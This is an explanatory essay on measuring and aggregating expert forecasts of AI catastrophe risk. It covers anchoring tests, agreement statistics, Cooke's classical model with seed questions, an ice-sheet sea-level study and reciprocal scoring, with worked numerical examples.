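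Later work was less encouraging. Grol-Prokopczyk et al. (2015) tested some of the most widely used health vignettes. People mostly seemed to use the categories consistently, but different countries and social groups understood the same fictional person as having quite different levels of health. Wand (2013), in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, likewise points out that vignettes remove the need to assume that everyone uses a scale alike, but require new assumptions. AI experts share more background than whole national populations do, but they may still disagree about a fictional disaster the same way they disagree about AI, with some expecting a quick recovery and others a collapse. A vignette for them should therefore state how things turned out.

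The guide's practical advice would be useful to anyone designing a form with reference events. People should answer the real question before they see the cases, because the cases could otherwise influence the answer. The cases should come in random order, so that people don't simply put one in each band. They should also be spread over the range where the answers fall. A vignette about a person who can run 500 miles in a day doesn't help measure how well people walk. Similarly, human extinction wouldn't help as a case on an AI form, because every expert would put it in the top band. CARMA's workbook deliberately does the opposite of the first recommendation by having assessors see the examples before they choose.

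### Showing half the panel a different example

An experiment can show whether a reference event affects raters' answers. The organisers split a panel at random, show each half a different event or number, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average in everything else, including how worried they are about AI.

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out in 1995 how to measure the pull. A *calibration group* first estimates a quantity without seeing any number. The researchers then take a low anchor and a high anchor from that group's answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, so that both are numbers some people would have given anyway. Other participants say whether the true value is above or below one of the two anchors before they estimate it. The anchoring index is

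(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. One of the questions was the length of the Mississippi, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index was 1,200 / 1,930, or 0.62. The index for the wheel of fortune was 0.36.

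For probabilities of catastrophe, the anchoring index needs to be calculated with logarithms. Suppose half of a panel first says whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 1 in 10, and the other half says whether it is above or below 1 in 100,000. Each half then gives its own estimates, and the medians are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The anchors differ by four orders of magnitude and the medians by one, so the index is 1/4, or 0.25. Ordinary subtraction would give (0.01 − 0.001) / (0.1 − 0.00001), or 0.09, which makes a tenfold difference between the two halves look negligible.

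Such a test needs a lot of experts. If individual answers have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, then with 100 people in each half, chance alone will often separate the medians by up to 0.7 orders of magnitude. With 20 in each half, it will often separate them by up to 1.5, so the tenfold difference in the example could be due to chance. Experts' knowledge is little reason to skip the test, because *What have I just done?* found that anchors affected people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgements of other people's.

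A reference event such as nuclear war is harder to test than a number, because it may also change what an expert thinks the question means, which is its purpose. The organisers can separate this effect from anchoring by asking the question in two ways. In one version, the outcome is "an AI-caused event that kills more than a million people". The death toll defines the outcome, so a remark about nuclear war or Hurricane Katrina doesn't change its meaning, and any gap between the two halves of the group is due to anchoring. In the other version, the outcome is "a catastrophe". If the gap is much larger there, the difference comes mostly from how experts interpret the word. The Metasurvey's question would have suited this test, since it didn't define "plausible" or the size of the war.

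### When agreement comes from the form

Panels often report how closely their members agree, and a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no better than if someone had shuffled their ratings. Krippendorff recommends relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

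Suppose two experts rate four hazards on a six-level scale that has no examples. One gives 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the other gives 3, 2, 6 and 5. Disagreement, measured as the squared difference between two ratings, averages 2.5 for ratings of the same hazard and about 6.7 across all pairs of the eight ratings. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.5/6.7, or about 0.63, which is slightly too low even for tentative conclusions. Now suppose the organisers print an example beside each level, and each hazard closely resembles one of the examples. Both experts find the matching example and copy its level, so alpha rises to 1.

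The experts may well have benefited, because they now use the levels in the same way. But they have supplied no new evidence about the hazards, and if the organisers put an example at the wrong level, everyone will repeat the mistake. This could happen with CARMA's job column, which mistakenly starts level 5 at 15,000 people. Ten careful assessors who followed the column exactly would agree that a loss of 20,000 jobs belongs in level 5, but by the column's other figures they would all be three levels too high.

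Alpha can also be misleadingly low. If every hazard on the list is severe and every expert rates each one a 5 or a 6, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so even minor differences between experts lower alpha considerably. Adding a few trivial hazards to the list will raise alpha even if the experts' ratings of the serious ones stay the same.

The organisers can also use the split panel here, giving each half its own set of examples and calculating alpha within each half and across the whole panel. If the experts agree closely within each half but much less across the whole panel, a good deal of the agreement within the halves came from the examples.

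## Testing experts on questions with known answers

A panel can agree closely and still be wrong, so analysts need to check experts' answers against facts. Since 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke has promoted a way of doing this, which he calls the classical model. Experts answer the questions that matter, which nobody can check yet, along with *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The better an expert does on the seed questions, the more weight the analyst gives that expert's other answers. Analysts have applied the method to volcanic eruptions, flight crews' errors and the chance that Asian carp will settle in Lake Erie.

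### Scoring experts on ten questions

An expert answers each seed question with three values. She gives the truth a 5 percent chance of lying below the lowest value, a 50 percent chance of lying below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of lying below the highest. The three values split the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall in each outer interval and 45 percent in each inner one.

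Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far an expert departs from this pattern with the formula

2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and *p* is the share that should have, so *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The result is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck. It comes from the upper tail of a standard distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom.

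Here are three imagined experts who each answered ten questions. The first four columns count the true answers in each interval.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Formula | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| Expert C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

Expert B expected one of the ten answers to fall outside his ranges, but five did. Expert A's score is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in each outer interval. Expert C's ranges were so wide that no answers fell outside them, but the formula lowers her score only slightly for this.

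A second score, the *information score*, therefore rewards narrow ranges. It compares an expert's distribution with a flat one that spreads probability evenly over all the plausible answers. If the expert gives an interval probability *p*, and the interval covers a fraction *w* of the plausible range, the score for one question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*w*). Suppose the plausible answers run from 0 to 100. Expert A gives 20, 50 and 80, which scores 0.23. Expert B gives 45, 50 and 55, which scores 1.76.

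An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. If A and B give ranges like these throughout, A's product is about 0.19 and B's is about 0.025, so A gets 88 percent of their combined weight. B's narrow ranges make his information score nearly eight times A's, but A's calibration score is about 60 times B's. The panel's combined answer is the weighted average of its members' distributions.

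Cooke also gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, which he sets to give the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. This often excludes even experts who did well, but he insists that he isn't rejecting them, since the remaining experts already cover what they said.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was almost 900,000 times the worst expert's, so analysts have good reason to tell them apart.

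The analyst chooses the weights to do well on the seed questions, so their success on those questions proves little. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, made this point in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat a simple average, which gives every expert the same weight, in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would do at least that well about one time in five.

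Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that removing questions one at a time biases the test against his method, and he later illustrated the problem with a coin. One expert says that the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and another says 20 percent. It then lands heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight. Removing one tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted panel gives the missing tail a probability of 32 percent, down from 50 percent. Removing a head does the reverse, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

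Cooke's own test in 2008 used 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. He set the weights using half of each study's questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen by chance about once in 200 times. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts.

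Colson and Cooke (2017) ran the most thorough check in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For each of the 33 newer studies, they set the weights using about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than a simple average in 26 studies, a result with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. Performance weights did worst in a study of how well surgical procedures work, where the simple average scored more than twice as high.

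The performance-weighted answers scored 3.4 times as high as the simple average on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on the held-out questions. The gain on the held-out questions came entirely from narrower ranges. The weighted answers were about twice as informative as the simple average, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. That may well be acceptable for estimating nitrogen in a river, but someone planning for a catastrophe has more reason to worry about a range that is too narrow. For that purpose, the simple average looks better than Colson and Cooke's headline result suggests.

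Cooke invented the method and co-wrote this defence of it with Colson, but they used another researcher's code and the data are public. Other researchers have found mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that an analysis of 62 studies favoured performance weights, while an analysis of 40 found no significant difference. They distrust the second because its figures don't match those from the standard software.

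Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to be honest about each question. Cooke scores an expert's answers as a set, and he defends this with an example. Two forecasters each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5 to 95 percent. For one forecaster, it rains exactly as often as she says. For the other, it never rains when he gives a probability below 50 percent and always rains when he gives one above. A common rule that scores each forecast separately gives him the better score, 0.835 to her 0.665. Cooke counts this against the rule because the second forecaster's probabilities are very inaccurate. But his forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration shows whether to take an expert's stated uncertainty at face value, and the person who knows most about a subject can be poorly calibrated.

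### Ice sheets and the sea

Climate scientists have used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) turned to experts in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* because computer models of ice sheets still have severe limitations and satellite records of the ice cover only about 25 years.

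In 2018 the team brought together 22 experts in two two-day workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. The experts estimated snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reprints one of the questions, in which experts give 5, 50 and 95 percent values for how many millimetres each process in Greenland will add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C. Because the question fixed the amount of warming, experts' views on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide did not affect their answers. The team weighted the experts by their answers to seed questions about their own field.

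| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues also included the expansion of warmer water and the melting of mountain glaciers, and could not rule out a total sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 with 5 °C of warming. That is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and they recommend that coastal planners consider it.

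The experts also estimated how likely one process was to exceed its 95th percentile if another had already done so. If the processes were unrelated, the answer would be 5 percent. The experts thought some were linked, and including those links raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent. Questionnaires about AI rarely include a similar question, although catastrophe scenarios often involve several safeguards failing together.

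An earlier ice-sheet panel, whose results appeared in 2013, gave a narrower range even though it considered more warming than 2 °C. Five years of research then made the experts less certain, partly because researchers had described new ways for ice to collapse.

Performance weights do not always improve on a simple average. The earlier panel had ten experts and 11 seed questions, and Colson and Cooke found that its weights scored about 12 percent worse on held-out questions. For the later panel, Bamber and colleagues report that the weighted answer did better than the simple average. But nobody will know which weights suited the question about 2100 until the end of the century.

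### Seed questions for AI

A test that distinguished good AI forecasters from bad ones would be valuable, because decisions can depend on which forecasters one believes. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the forecasting tournament's figures to ask whether speeding up science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one version of his model implies that anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare should oppose faster science. That threshold is much higher with the superforecasters' figures.

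Seed questions about benchmark results would be the easiest to write. An expert could give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for the score of a company's next model on a programming or biology test, and the answer would be known within months. These questions are precise and plentiful, but they test whether an expert understands how fast AI systems are improving, which is only part of what makes a catastrophe likely.

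Questions based on documented AI incidents come closer to the subject. Investigators' reports on incidents in 2026 could supply figures such as how many computers an AI agent reached, how long it ran before anyone noticed, or what the clean-up cost. But an expert who follows the news may already know the main figures, in which case the question tests memory. The analyst would have to ask before a report comes out, or choose details that few people have read. Companies also decide much of what they disclose, so the incidents with good figures may not be typical.

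Near-term forecasts can cover harm as well as capability. The experts in the Delphi study estimated how much damage each AI risk would do by 2030, and by 2031 researchers could compare those estimates with events. But each risk would provide only one result per period, and whether AI caused a given loss would be open to dispute.

All three kinds of question share a statistical problem. The calibration score treats the answers as independent, but many facts about AI are correlated. If progress is faster than expected, benchmark scores, spending and misuse may all exceed expectations at once. If ten seed questions were so closely correlated that the true answers always fell in the same interval, even an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would always score badly. All ten answers would fall in one inner interval 90 percent of the time, giving a calibration score of 0.001, and in one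 outer interval the other 10 percent of the time, giving a score of practically zero.

Cooke knows this can happen and accepts it. He thinks a decision-maker wants experts whose errors are independent and who do not need to learn from the test. That is reasonable when the seed questions concern many different rivers or gas pipes. For AI, an analyst could easily reward whoever guessed a single trend correctly.

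### What resolved forecasts have shown so far

The 2022 tournament included 45 questions with nearer dates, some of which work like seed questions. When asked how much a developer would have spent by 2024 on the largest single AI training run, the superforecasters answered $35 million and the experts $65 million. In September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected both figures to prove too low, with the superforecasters further off. He also thought the experts might be more accurate on AI questions generally, because the field was moving quickly, while the superforecasters did better elsewhere.

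Even if the experts forecast spending more accurately, that would not make their estimate of extinction right. Karger found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made nearly the same near-term forecasts. People who give the same answers to every seed question get the same score, so scoring those answers can hardly distinguish the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. This is what one would expect if the questions could not separate the two groups, and it supports neither group's estimate.

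Writing better questions is difficult. In the institute's later project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, participants searched for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. The best one they found would, on average, narrow a gap of roughly 25 percentage points by about one. Both sides spent 50 to 100 hours on the project and, according to Karger, largely understood each other's arguments.

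One question came closer to the central disagreement: whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. They gave a "yes" only about a 1 percent chance, so they expected to learn little from the question. But a question on which one side is nearly certain and the other is not can distinguish between them, which a forecast of spending cannot do. An analyst looking for seed questions about AI catastrophe would do well to start with such disagreements, even if that leaves only a handful of questions.

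### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Researchers can't wait to see whether extinction forecasts come true, so some score forecasters on something they can observe sooner. In *reciprocal scoring*, as Karger and colleagues describe it, an organiser randomly divides forecasters with good records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. If one team predicts that the other's median for the chance of an engineered pandemic will be 3 percent, and it is 2 percent, the organiser can score the prediction the same day. The organiser can pair every question that can't be checked with one about the other team's median.

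The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Such a contest gives players little reason to seek the truth, a weakness that reciprocal scoring tries to avoid. If the other team is carefully trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer should be to do the same. Karger and colleagues want rules that discourage alternatives such as teams colluding or everyone making the same lazy guess. They concede that on these questions there is "only intersubjective truth".

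They also regard the method as an imperfect stand-in for real accuracy and would rely on it only where it makes estimates less erratic, reduces systematic bias or helps predict things that researchers can check. Karger and others found earlier that people's scores for predicting one another and for predicting events were highly correlated on short-run questions. That is encouraging, but the other team usually knows something about the answer to such questions.

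If the other team shares a mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent and knows that the other team will say 1 percent. She gets a perfect score by writing 1 percent and a bad one by writing what she believes. Forecasters can also all score perfectly without having thought about AI if everyone expects everyone else to repeat a well-known figure, such as Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. The researchers in the NLP Community Metasurvey predicted almost exactly how many colleagues would agree with the statement about nuclear war, but their accuracy isn't evidence about the danger itself.

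Participants in the tournament gave their own estimates separately, so we can check whether the best predictors of others were more or less worried about extinction. Such a pattern would be a weak reason to side with them, because it could easily arise without any special insight. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the other team's median is 1 percent and each forecaster guesses the geometric mean of that and her own estimate. Someone who believes 1 percent is exactly right. Someone who believes 16 percent guesses 4 percent, and someone who believes a sixteenth of 1 percent guesses a quarter of 1 percent. The last two forecasters' own estimates differ from the median by the same ratio, but the worried forecaster's guess is off by 3 percentage points and the unworried one's by 0.75. A rule that squares errors in percentage points would penalise the worried one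 16 times as heavily.

Under that rule, the best scorers will mostly have moderate or low estimates and the worst will mostly have high ones, whatever the true risk. An organiser could remove part of this effect by scoring errors as ratios. Forecasters near the consensus would still have an advantage, because they can predict the consensus by reporting their own estimates.

### From common events to unprecedented ones

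Every test described here checks experts on one kind of question and relies on their skill carrying over to another. Even Colson and Cooke's validation has this limitation, because the held-out questions were also seed questions, written by the same analysts about the same field, with answers that someone could find. Colson and Cooke note that people rarely get to observe the quantities a panel was set up to estimate. Their results therefore show only that skill carries over from some checkable questions to others.

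Accuracy on test questions may be a good guide to how well someone can forecast a volcano, since the next eruption will probably resemble earlier ones, but it is a much weaker guide for extinction from AI. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well probably understands how quickly AI systems improve, but may have no special knowledge of whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time or whether a damaged society would recover. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their reputation on geopolitical questions over short periods in fairly ordinary times, as Karger notes, and that experience may help least with a rapidly changing technology.

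Testing people directly on rare events would take an enormous number of questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none will happen if she is right, so her estimate begins to look too high if none does. Getting equally strong evidence against an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events. The ten or so seed questions in a typical study can show that an expert's 90 percent ranges are far too narrow, but they cannot distinguish someone who overstates tiny probabilities from someone who understates them.

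The classical model also needs a limit on how extreme an answer can be. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every value the experts gave and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. Suppose a panel estimates how many people AI accidents will kill by 2035, and the experts' values run from 10 deaths to 10 million. On a logarithmic scale, that range covers six orders of magnitude, so the extension adds 0.6 at the top and raises the limit to about 40 million deaths. Each expert left a 5 percent chance that the toll would exceed her highest value, but the model spreads that 5 percent only over tolls up to 40 million. It therefore assigns human extinction a probability of zero, even if every expert on the panel thinks it possible.
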